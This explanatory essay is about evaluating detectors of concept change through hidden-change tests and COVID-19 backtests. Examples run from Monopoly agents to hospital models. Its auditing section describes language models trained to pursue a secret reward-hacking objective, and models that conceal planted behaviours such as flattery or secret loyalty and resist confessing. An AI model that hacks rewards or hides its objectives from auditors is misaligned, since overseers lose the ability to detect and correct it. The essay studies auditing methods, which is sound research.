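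Distance and uncertainty can even move in opposite directions. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied language models trained with different strengths of a setting that keeps them close to their starting behaviour. As the setting increased, the models' responses moved closer to the reward model's training data, so a distance score would have indicated less risk, while disagreement within an ensemble of reward models steadily increased. The rank correlations with the setting were −1.00 for distance and +1.00 for disagreement, although these give only the direction of the changes, not their size. The paper's main claim is that this cautious training amplifies reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. If so, the distance score would have fallen as the reward hacking it was supposed to detect got worse.

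## Tests in which the change is hidden from the people looking for it

In most of the tests described so far, the people who ran the detector also knew what it ought to find. Guille-Escuret and colleagues, for example, chose the kinds of outlier in BROAD and ran the detectors on them. Experimenters in that position can adjust a setting after a poor result, even without meaning to. A hidden-change test divides the work between two teams to prevent this. One team decides whether to plant a change, and the other has to look for it without knowing what it is, when it starts or whether it exists.

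Suppose a hospital wants to test a detector for the concept of consent (the numbers are invented). An outside team prepares 20 sets of patient records, each covering a year. In ten sets, the laboratory starts reading patients' genomes from routine blood samples before December, while patients keep signing the old consent form. Five sets contain a harmless change, such as a new layout for the form, and five contain no change. The builders hand over a finished detector. It raises an alarm after the genome change in seven of the ten sets that contain it, a detection rate of 70%. It also raises an alarm in two of the sets with a harmless change and one of the unchanged sets, a false-alarm rate of 3/10, or 30%. The test includes these other ten sets because without them, a detector that always raised an alarm in December would get a perfect score.

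Researchers have run tests of this type on game-playing agents, household sensors, image classifiers and language models.

### SAIL-ON and its Monopoly tournaments

SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) was a research programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* summary, AI systems could beat world-class players at chess and Go but adapted poorly to the changing conditions that troops face, such as unfamiliar terrain or an adversary's surprise actions. The programme counted a situation as novel if it violated a stated or unstated assumption in an agent's model of the world.

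*Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programme had one group build the generators that produce novelties and a separate group build agents to detect and cope with them. A working group sorted novelties into eight levels. Three concern single things (objects, agents and actions), and three concern several things at once (relations, interactions and rules). The last two are goals (what other agents want) and events (series of changes that no agent directly caused).

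Monopoly was one of the main test beds. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe an early version of this test that used three simpler types of novelty. An attribute novelty changes a property of something familiar. A class novelty adds a new kind of thing, such as a building other than a house or hotel. A representation novelty changes how the game is laid out, such as by scrambling the squares on the board.

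How much a novelty matters can depend on small details. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them, and Boardwalk and Park Place share a colour. If the evaluators turn Boardwalk lime green, it forms its own colour group, so its owner can build on it without owning Park Place. If they turn both properties lime green, the board looks just as unusual but the game hardly changes. Reacting only to the first change would be closer to what a splintering detector should do, since a detector that reacted to both would be sensitive to appearance.

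In each trial, the agent plays a tournament. The first few games follow the normal rules, and from some point on every game contains the novelty. In a tournament of 40 games, for instance, the first nine might be normal and the other 31 changed. The agent's builders don't know which game the novelty starts in. The agent has to signal once it is confident that something has changed, and keep winning. The evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 novelties for these trials. They kept the novelty generator secret but published a different one for practice.

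The secrecy relies partly on trust. A change in the rules can also alter the format of the data the simulator sends the agent, and an agent could detect that without understanding the game. Kejriwal and Thomas write that teams are expected not to exploit such cues.

The programme's main detection score is the share of correctly detected trials. Suppose a change starts on day 40 of a trial. An alarm on day 52 counts as a correct detection, with a delay of 12 days. An alarm on day 35 is a false positive, and the trial can't count as correct. If no alarm comes, the agent has missed the change. The programme scores delay separately because otherwise an agent could avoid early false alarms by waiting as long as possible.

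DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)* describes image and video tests in which the evaluators ran each task in two versions. In one version, the agent had to notice the change itself. In the other, it received a "red light" marking where the novelty began. An agent that does badly only in the first version has a detection problem, while one that does badly in both can't handle the change even when it knows about it.

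### How well the Monopoly agents did

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports an early independent evaluation in which the paper's agent matched or beat the best competing team in every category of detection. The table gives the share of trials the agent detected correctly, with the best competitor's share in brackets.

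| Type of novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class (new kinds of object or action) | 40% (20%) | 47% (20%) | 48% (24%) |
| Attribute (such as rents and mortgage rates) | 90% (80%) | 90% (90%) | 75% (20%) |
| Representation (positions and colour groups) | 52% (3%) | 32% (13%) | 32% (20%) |

The difficulty levels describe how hard a novelty is to cope with, not how hard it is to detect, so the scores need not fall from left to right. The agent did best on attributes, probably because it kept a list of expected values and could read many of the current ones directly from the game. Other changes were less direct; to notice a loaded die, for example, it had to estimate the odds from a series of rolls.

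*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) describes a similar approach that stores the game as a graph of facts and rules. For instance, the graph records that Baltic Avenue costs $80 and that rolling a five from there takes a player to Vermont Avenue. Any new, missing or altered link in the graph counts as a novelty.

Two years later, a larger team that included five of the six people behind the 2021 agent reported much better results in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Their agent compares the state of the game with what the rules predict. If a player with $500 pays the usual $50 fine to leave jail, the agent expects the player to have $450. If the player has $477 instead, the agent can work out that the fine has changed to $23.

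The evaluation was blind in both directions, since the evaluators knew nothing about the agent's methods either. It covered more than 60 novelties in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The novelties concerned actions, interactions and relations, each at three levels of difficulty, which made nine categories. The agent detected all the novelties in eight categories and 80% in the ninth, relations at the hard level. It raised no false alarms.

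A detector can miss a change because it never encounters it. One relation novelty of this type requires a player to improve all the properties in a colour group together. If the rule applies only to the green group, which is among the hardest to complete, an agent that never owns the whole group will never encounter it. Similarly, a detector for consent could miss a new practice if it monitors a hospital where the practice is legal but nobody has used it yet.

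It is hard to say how much of the improvement since 2021 would carry over to new kinds of change. The two evaluations used different types of novelty, and with 60 novelties in nine categories, each category's score is based on only about seven. The teams also had time to learn what kinds of novelty the evaluators tend to introduce. According to Kejriwal and Thomas, the evaluators periodically released small sets of novelties they had already used to help teams prepare for the next round.

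The team's detector could also check an exact prediction after each move, because Monopoly has a complete set of written rules and the detector could use the game simulator. No detector of value concepts would have this advantage, because nobody can write down exact predictions about consent for every case in a hospital. Even in Monopoly, the agent had no explicit model of its opponents' strategies, which Thai and colleagues name as a limitation. A change in what the other players wanted would therefore be harder for it to detect than a change in a fine.

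### Eight kinds of change in a home

*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) tested all eight levels on data from homes with motion, door, light and temperature sensors. The task was to recognise which of 11 activities a resident was doing, such as cooking, sleeping or taking medicine. Each trial covered 200 days, and a change began at a random point between days 30 and 50. The builders of the detector, OTACON, didn't learn what the changes were until the evaluation was over.

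OTACON learns how probable different sensor readings are in normal conditions, then scores how surprising each new reading x is as −log p(x). A reading with a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores about 4.6. A single surprising reading is weak evidence of a change, so OTACON looks for a lasting change in the whole stream. It also monitors the activity classifier's outputs and performance.

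The table gives the results from 90 trials at each level. The average delay covers only the trials in which OTACON detected the change correctly.

| Level | Change in the home | Correctly detected | Average delay (days) | False alarm before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | More sensors start working | 17% | 103 | 0% |
| Agents | The resident's habits jump ahead by one to ten months | 94% | 14 | 3% |
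| Actions | Another person's behaviour replaces some or all of the resident's | 90% | 7 | 2% |
| Relations | The sensors in one room stop working | 17% | 95 | 1% |
| Interactions | One to three visitors are in the home | 91% | 1 | 9% |
| Rules | Cold makes the motion sensors go off at random | 57% | 37 | 11% |
| Goals | The resident pretends to go out more often | 87% | 19 | 0% |
| Events | Daily activities speed up | 22% | 48 | 0% |

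Holder and colleagues point out that the changes OTACON usually missed, which they call nuisance novelties, had little effect on how well the classifier recognised activities. On this view, OTACON's low scores for new sensors and for sensors that stop working are not very worrying, even though the official measure counts the undetected changes as misses.

Both that defence and the definition of harm that Nguyen and colleagues used assume that accuracy is what matters. "Sleep" and "cook" kept their meaning throughout each trial, and the evaluation gave the agent its running accuracy, but a hospital has no such score for consent.

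In the case closest to human values, a resident pretends to go out. Holder and colleagues based it on elderly residents who wanted to satisfy caregivers who kept encouraging them to take walks. The door sensors record an apparent departure, but the resident never goes for the walk. OTACON detected this change in 87% of trials, but it relied on the pattern of the events, since the false outings were much shorter than real ones and came at odd times. A resident who waited outside for an hour would have been harder to detect.

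The false-alarm rates look low partly because each one covers only the 30 to 50 normal days before the change. Across the eight levels, OTACON raised a false alarm in an average of 3.3% of trials. If false alarms came at a steady rate, about a quarter of homes would have at least one in a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to.

Holder and colleagues also tried two standard methods for detecting drift in data. The first monitors the classifier's errors for a rise. It raised a false alarm in every trial with its default settings, and in at least 76% of trials at every level after some tuning. The second monitors individual features of the data for changes. It got 90% correct on the cold-weather change, better than OTACON, but its false-alarm rate was between 63% and 88% at five of the eight levels.

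The second method had few false alarms only for actions, interactions and rules, the three levels that used the first two of the four homes. Since a false alarm comes before the change, its cause must lie in the home's ordinary data, not in the type of novelty. The table therefore doesn't separate how detectable a type of change is from how regular life is in the home where the evaluators planted it. OTACON's own scores could have the same problem.

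*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a test based on the video game Angry Birds, applies each of eight novelties to each of five physical tasks, such as rolling or falling objects, which gives 40 combinations. A tester can then see whether a detector has trouble with a novelty in every task or only in one. However, the old solution always stops working when a novelty begins, so an agent can detect the change just by noticing that it has started to fail. Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that this makes detection trivial, and they built the test mainly to measure adaptation. The same shortcut may inflate detection scores in any test whose planted changes always damage performance.

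### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

The SAIL-ON evaluators hid changes from an agent and its builders. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues hid flaws from people inspecting image classifiers. In their motivating example, an engineer receives a model meant to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, but nobody has told her this. The question is whether tools that explain the model's decisions would lead her to the tag.

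The team planted three signals in training images, which were X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class, for example with children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a classifier f had come to rely on the signal for class j, the team measured

score = P( f(x with the signal added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

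If a model places 200 X-rays in classes other than j, and adding the tag moves 180 of them into j, the score is 180/200 = 0.9. The team called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class. This check matters because a planted signal is not a flaw if the model ignores it.

They tested three families of explanation:

- feature attribution, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the model most
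- concept activation, which measures how much the model's answer depends on a concept that the user has specified, such as stripes
- training-point ranking, which lists the training images that had the most influence on a given answer

Three measures score how similar two explanations are. The first compares a spurious model's explanation for an image that contains the signal with the true explanation, which points only to the signal. High similarity means that an engineer can use the tool to confirm a suspicion. The second compares the explanations for a spurious model and a normal model on images without the signal. High similarity is bad here, since an engineer who looks only at such images would see nothing unusual about the spurious model. The third compares the explanations for the two models on images that contain the signal. If they look alike, the tool may wrongly suggest that a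 normal model relies on the signal.

When the signal was known, feature attribution and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective at detecting the blur. When the signal was unknown, no method conclusively revealed the spurious models. Feature attribution also tended to indicate falsely that normal models depended on the planted signals.

The team then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to deploy, from "definitely not" to "definitely". The team told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. In each group, participants used one of three explanation tools or saw only the model's predictions. None of the tools helped the uninformed group detect the flaw. Even in the informed group,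 the team found evidence of a benefit only for concept activation, and only when the signals were visible.

This is good evidence that hiding the answer matters. A tester who had asked only whether a highlighted image "shows" the tag would have concluded that feature attribution works, because the tester already knew about the tag. The same weakness is more obvious in concept activation, because someone has to name the concept before the tool can test for it.

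The second measure is quite strict, however, because it assumes that the engineer never sees an image with the signal, although the training data contain many and she might come across one. So part of the gap between known and unknown signals comes from looking at the wrong images, and searching for unusual training images might close some of it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, claiming that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals. It proposes a score that is comparable across all types of explanation, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used image similarity for one family and statistical tests for the other two. Because the disagreement is partly about how to measure usefulness, the result for feature attribution with real users is more reliable than any ranking of the three families.

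### Auditing games with language models

A flaw in a language model can be much harder to describe than a tag in the corner of an X-ray. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret goal and then challenged other researchers to find it. They first trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws from the documents that this second stage had not rewarded, which suggests that it had learned the general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits.

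Four teams searched a model for concerning behaviour and its cause without knowing the model's objective or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders on the model's internal activity, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

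Auditors probably need inside access to find flaws of this type, but only one team worked without it. The training data also gave unusually direct clues, because they included documents that described the flaws, and a goal that arose by accident would not come with such documents. The game used a single model that did have a hidden objective, so it doesn't measure how often auditors would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

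*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of game into a larger benchmark. It has 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked directly. The auditor is an AI agent that can use different sets of tools, so the team could compare the tools on the same models.

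The most effective tools used other language models to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. The team that had only prompts failed in the earlier game, but the two tests differed in their models, their auditors and the number of prompts the auditors could try. Tools that generate varied prompts may also be better at finding behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation than at finding an objective that explains many separate habits.

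These audits look for a tendency that a model already has, and an auditor can spend days on one model. A splintering detector has to score each situation as it arises, and the model may not have changed at all. In the genome example, the trouble comes from a new laboratory practice, so there is no hidden objective to find. The auditing games are useful examples of how to run a hidden-change test, but a team that succeeds in one has not shown that it can build a splintering detector.

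### What the builders still know

Even when the change is secret, builders know a good deal about the test. Teams in SAIL-ON knew that they would play Monopoly, that each trial would contain one novelty, and that the novelty would persist once it started. Holder and colleagues define novelty as a sudden, lasting change, and OTACON's method fits this definition. OTACON's developers also invented mock novelties to decide how often the method should retrain after an alarm.

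Changes to a value concept need not be sudden or separate. A hospital might extend its use of blood samples a little each year, with no single day on which consent breaks down. Several changes might also happen at once and mask one another. A test that contains only sudden, separate changes can't measure how a detector would handle either case, however well the evaluators hide those changes.

Releasing old novelties lets teams improve their agents, but it also weakens the secrecy, because teams learn the evaluators' habits. The same applies to *AuditBench*, whose models Sheshadri and colleagues have released. The investigating agent may still start without knowing which behaviour a model has, but the people who build its tools can now study all 14 behaviours. A tester who wants changes to be unknown to the builders as well as the detector has to keep inventing new ones.

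### The limits of the planter's imagination

Evaluators can plant only changes that they can think of, and sometimes they can't produce even those. For the smart-home tests, OTACON's developers prepared it for new activities that would not fit any of the 11 labels. Such activities would have been the closest thing in these tests to a concept breaking down, and so the most relevant to splintering. The evaluators considered them but left them out of the hidden test because they had no real data on new activities.

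The choice of changes can also determine the score. OTACON's average rate of correct detection across the eight levels is 59%. The average would have been 91% if the evaluators had planted only the changes in habits, residents, visitors and goals, and 19% if they had planted only the changes in sensors and the speed of daily life. The quality of the detector, the trials and the secrecy would have been the same in both cases. A single detection rate from a hidden-change test is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the evaluators planted, which they can publish only after the test.

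SAIL-ON's hierarchy helps with this because it prompts evaluators to cover goals and events as well as the more obvious changes to objects. Someone testing a detector for consent could write a similar list, with entries such as new kinds of patient, new procedures, new relationships between patients and relatives, and new legal rules. This would make evaluators less likely to plant ten versions of the same idea. Even so, each level is very broad. "Rules" covers both a different jail fine in Monopoly and a law that lets a relative consent on a patient's behalf, and a detector that catches the first change can't be assumed to catch the second.

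Using several independent teams to plant changes, or a language model to generate scenarios, would widen the sample further. But people and models that have learned from the same culture may still miss the same things.

### Are planted changes easier to find?

A planted change may also differ from a natural one of the same kind. Evaluators want their changes to have an effect, since a novelty that the agent can avoid is useless for measuring adaptation. Gamage and colleagues, for example, designed every task in *NovPhy* so that no solution could bypass the novelty. Natural changes can be avoidable, and even a good detector may miss those, as with the rule that the Monopoly agent never triggered. Tests that exclude avoidable changes will therefore make detectors look better than they are.

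*AuditBench* provides more direct evidence that auditors' success rates depend on how the behaviour was planted as well as on the auditors' tools. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. Better adversarial training, which teaches a model not to confess under pressure, made auditing harder still.

This doesn't prove that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, because all 56 models have planted flaws. Natural flaws could even be easier for an audit tool to find, since Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to conceal what they do, while a flaw that arises by accident may not be concealed. To learn which kind is easier to find, a tester would need a set of natural flaws discovered in some other way.

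For changes in the world, the equivalent test would compare planted changes with real ones that happened in the same setting. Holder and colleagues did not make this full comparison, but they built several of their changes from recordings of real events, such as visits to the home. They chose the date and spliced the recordings in. The splice could create an abrupt break that a real visitor would not cause, which would make the change easier for a detector of abrupt changes to find.

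### Who decides whether there was a change?

The great advantage of a hidden-change test over most other tests is that the people who planted the change know what it was. Research on deception detectors, which predict when an AI system is being strategically deceptive, shows why this matters. To measure how reliable such a detector is, a tester needs examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack these examples and face several obstacles in collecting them. They consider a number of workarounds valuable but insufficient alone.

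One possible reply is for researchers to plant the deception themselves, so that they know the label. This works well when anyone can check the change, as with a jail fine of $23 or a hospital tag, but less well for a language model. Training a model to have a secret objective provides a label for the whole model, but doesn't show which of its answers are deceptive. The training may also have produced something other than the intended objective, such as a set of habits that only resembles it. Marks and colleagues partly addressed this by checking the model's behaviour on flaws it had not been trained to exploit, and Adebayo and colleagues did something similar with their score. Any hidden-change test needs such a check before the search begins.

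Another reply is that imperfect tests can support one another, since Smith and colleagues say only that the workarounds are insufficient alone. If a detector did well on flaws planted by several methods and on a few natural cases, it would be strange to dismiss all the results because each test has a weakness. This seems reasonable if the weaknesses differ, but planting the same behaviour in 50 models by the same method would not help much.

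The team that plants a change knows when it happened, but not whether it caused a value concept to break down. In the hospital example, the outside team knows when the laboratory began to read genomes, but patients may disagree about whether the old form stopped being valid consent on that day. Before the test, the team could ask a group of patients, doctors and lawyers to judge the cases, and count a breakdown wherever they disagree much more than they do about ordinary cases. The detector's builders would still not know what to look for, but the answer key would depend on whom the team asked.

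## The COVID-19 pandemic as a test that nobody planted

Evaluators can only plant changes that they have thought of. A backtest instead uses past changes that nobody intended as a test. The tester freezes a model and its detector at a past date, then runs them on the data that followed, in the original order. The main results are the delay between the start of the change and the first alarm, and the number of false alarms in the stable months before the change.

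In an invented example, a hospital freezes a detector at the end of 2018 and runs it on each week's patients. The detector raises three alarms in the 60 weeks before the hospital's first COVID-19 patient, so its false-alarm rate is one week in 20. Its next alarm comes 18 days after that patient arrives. This delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged one week in 20 at random would have a 14% chance of raising an alarm in any given three weeks (1 − 0.95³) and could seem to have caught the pandemic promptly.

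### Keeping hindsight out

Anyone who backtests a 2018 hospital model on the pandemic today knows about COVID-19, but the people who trained the model did not. Repairs can also depend on hindsight. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of a German university hospital, reports that the researchers could adjust their models only in retrospect because nobody could foresee how far the data would change.

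A detector's features can introduce hindsight into the test. Hospital records from 2018 had no field for coronavirus test results, so a detector that uses this field relies on knowledge of the shift it is supposed to discover. A detector built on a recent language model has the same problem, because the model was trained on extensive text about the pandemic.

A tester should also choose the threshold, the length of the time window and the number of cases per test using only data from before the freeze date. Someone who tries ten window lengths on data from 2020 and reports the one with the earliest alarm has tuned the detector to the pandemic. The tester must define the start of the event beforehand as well, since a detection delay counted from the first local patient can be weeks shorter than one counted from the first reports abroad.

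Writing down the plan in advance helps even if the plan then fails, because readers need the original plan to judge later decisions. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested detectors on planted changes to chest X-rays. They wrote their protocol and fixed their thresholds before looking at any results on the changed images. Both classifiers fell short of the minimum accuracy they had set, and the protocol didn't cover that case. They kept the classifiers, disclosed the decision and narrowed their claims.

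### Chest X-rays before and during the first wave

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on the pandemic, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their classifier predicts 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They used 10,000 scans from the first half of 2016 to adapt it to the hospitals and validated it on scans from the second half, so its training data contained no cases of COVID-19.

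They compared four ways of noticing a change:

- tracking the classifier's accuracy, which requires correct labels
- comparing the images, after a network called an autoencoder has compressed each one to 512 numbers
- comparing the classifier's 14 outputs, without using any labels
- comparing the compressed images and the outputs together

The last three methods use the same statistical test. For the pandemic, the team drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The test measures how far apart the two groups are, then repeatedly shuffles the images into two random groups. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is below 0.05 and the detector raises an alarm.

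The classifier's average AUROC barely changed during the first wave, so tracking it gave no warning. The combined detector signalled the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, "though with a delay". The main article doesn't state how long the delay was, how many alarms came in quiet months, or when the image and output detectors would have signalled the pandemic on their own. The results are good evidence that the combined detector could register the change, but without these details it is hard to judge how useful its alarms would have been.

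The missing false-alarm count matters because Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing. At the 5% level, one independent test a month from 2017 to 2019 would produce about two false alarms on average even if nothing changed, with an 84% chance of at least one. Seasonal illness could cause more.

Some of the delay comes from the design. A 30-day window that closes soon after the first patients arrive contains mostly ordinary images. Because public health measures kept many other patients away from hospital, the team also lengthened the window when it held fewer than 500 images, which could slow detection further.

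The team also describes both periods as moving forward through time, which explains how the detector could signal the end of the wave as well as its beginning. But once both periods contain COVID-19 patients, comparing them no longer reveals a lasting change. Armstrong's colour-and-shape example has the same problem, and the remedy is to compare new data with the original training data as well as with recent months.

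### How many images a detector needs

Kore and colleagues studied how sample size affects detection, using shifts they created by adding patients of one type. For a 10% shift towards men in a sample of 500, for instance, they drew 450 patients in the usual way and added 50 men. With 500 images in each group, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even for the largest shifts. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once the shift reached 40%.

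The dataset contains about 4,000 usable images a month on average (239,235/60), so even this large hospital system would need a month to collect the bigger sample. A small hospital might need many months. A tester who reports only that a detector "works with 4,000 images" leaves out how long a hospital would take to collect them.

Sensitivity also depended on which patients the team added. The combined detector picked up a 5% shift towards patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% shift towards patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. They first suspected that increases in rare groups are easier to detect, but an increase in inpatients, the most common type of patient, was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients. A developer therefore can't use the pandemic result to predict how large some other change would have to be before the detector caught it.

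### A second replay, on hospital records

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication, although its team overlaps with Kore's and it used different data. The team trained a model on hospital records from 2010 to 2018 to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, then replayed the records from 2019 and 2020. The full study covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The team chose its detector using artificial changes, such as added noise, so the pandemic did not influence the choice.

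The detector found no shift when the team compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. With a 14-day rolling window, it found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Whether the pandemic counts as a miss or a detection therefore depends on the window, so the tester has to choose the window beforehand.

Subasri and colleagues also used the alarms to decide when to retrain the model. They tried various p-value thresholds, sample sizes and retraining periods, apparently on the same data that they used to measure the benefit, so hindsight may have inflated it. They report an average gain of 0.44 in AUROC over a model that they never updated, which is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the model without updates would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance, yet elsewhere they report AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model on several groups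 of diagnoses.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

These replays took place years later, but some hospitals were already using a model daily when the pandemic arrived. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial model, warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts in four health systems and aligned the weeks to each health system's first COVID-19 case.

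| Week | Patients in hospital per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before the first case | 10,001 to 10,364 | 863 to 983 | 8.5% to 9.6% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| One week later | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Two weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Three weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Four weeks later | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

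These figures are enough for a small backtest of a monitor that raises an alarm when a week's value exceeds the highest value from the eight weeks before the first case. When applied to the number of alerts, the monitor raises an alarm two weeks after the week of the first case. Using the share of patients with an alert triggers the alarm one week earlier, because the number of hospital patients was falling while the number of alerts held steady.

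This small test also breaks the rules against hindsight. The monitor's rule was chosen after looking at the table, and it can't raise a false alarm in the eight earlier weeks because those weeks set its threshold. Measuring its false-alarm rate would require a separate quiet period.

The University of Michigan relied on people instead, pausing the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation because nurses reported that there were too many. The alerts may still have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They add that even accurate alerts might have been a poor guide, since many hospitals had built their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

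### Did the labels change their meaning?

During the pandemic, X-rays began to show a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs, while visits for other illnesses fell. Both are changes in the inputs and in how often diseases occur. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* calls the arrival of COVID-19 pneumonia alongside bacterial pneumonia a concept shift, in which a new class appears or an old one evolves. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* also calls the pandemic concept drift, but its evidence is that hospitals admitted more high-risk patients, which could equally be a change in inputs.

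In the X-ray study, labels such as "lung opacity" kept their meaning because they describe what is visible. "Pneumonia" still applied to many COVID-19 patients, but it became a worse guide to treatment. None of the classifier's 14 labels stood for COVID-19, so the classifier could keep its AUROC even though its output could not include the most important fact about a patient.

The official definition of severe sepsis in a national measure of US hospital care changed for patients discharged from 1 July 2020. In *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, a presentation for hospitals, Albritton and Witt (2020) explained that reviewers now had to record severe sepsis as absent if a clinician had documented suspected or confirmed COVID-19. The Quality Reporting Center later confirmed that this applied to documentation at any time during the stay. Two patients with otherwise identical records could therefore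 receive different labels if one left hospital on 30 June and the other on 1 July.

Medical researchers drew the boundary differently. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, counted sepsis caused by the coronavirus as sepsis and found it in 28.2% of hospitalisations with a positive test. In their first quarter of data, 33.4% of these sepsis patients died, while mortality for presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5% throughout the study. The choice also greatly affects the statistics. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* puts sepsis during the pandemic at 6.7% of hospital patients with COVID-19 cases included and 4.5% without them.

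I think this is the clearest case of splintering in the pandemic studies. Before COVID-19, "a dangerous reaction to infection" and "a condition that calls for the usual sepsis treatment" mostly described the same patients, although influenza caused some exceptions. COVID-19 produced many patients who fit the first description but not the second. A hospital that wants to know who is in danger should count these patients, but it may have good reason to leave them out when checking whether staff gave antibiotics within three hours.

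The X-ray detectors could not distinguish such a change from the others. Their test produces a single p-value for any difference between two groups of images, and Kore and colleagues write that there is not yet a trustworthy automatic method for finding the cause. Patients were alike before and after the rule of 1 July, so a detector that uses only patient records would have had no change to detect.

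A detector can raise an alarm over a change that has no effect on the classifier's output. A classifier's last step is z = Wh + b, where h is its internal description of an image, W and b are fixed numbers, and z is its output before conversion to probabilities. As a control, Badea and colleagues added a change δ to h, chosen so that Wδ = 0. This leaves the output exactly the same, because W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. A detector that monitored the internal description flagged all six changes of this type, while one that monitored the outputs flagged none. Output monitoring avoids this kind of false alarm, but it can miss a new disease that the classifier treats as a familiar one.

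None of these studies tested a concept such as priority for scarce care, which would test values more directly. A hospital with enough beds can admit both the sickest patients and those most likely to benefit, so its records may not show which of the two "priority" means. When beds run short, the hospital has to choose between them. A detector that scored patients one at a time could miss the shortage, because it is a fact about the hospital and each patient's record could still look ordinary.

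### Wild-Time and slower changes

Testers can apply the same method to changes that have no single dramatic cause. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built six tasks from five dated datasets. In their main test, they train a model on the earlier years and test it on the later ones. In a second test, they update the model at each time step and test it on the next few steps. The table gives the main results for ordinary training. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for deaths in hospital, which are scored by AUROC × 100.

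| Task | Years | Score on training years | Score on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a school yearbook photo | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Subject category of a research paper | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

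The six scores fall by an average of 11.5 points, or about 15% in relative terms. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which doesn't match the results for ordinary training. None of the 12 other methods was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

The labelling of the research papers changed over time. Papers on attacks against neural networks first appeared mainly in the security category, then increasingly in machine learning. A similar title could receive a different label in a later year, which is closer to a change in a concept than new hairstyles in yearbooks are.

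Testing a detector on *Wild-Time* would require the same additions as for WILDS, including harmless shifts, because Yao and colleagues also chose only datasets with a substantial drop in performance. They required gradual change and left out sudden shifts. The hospital data end in 2019, just before the pandemic.

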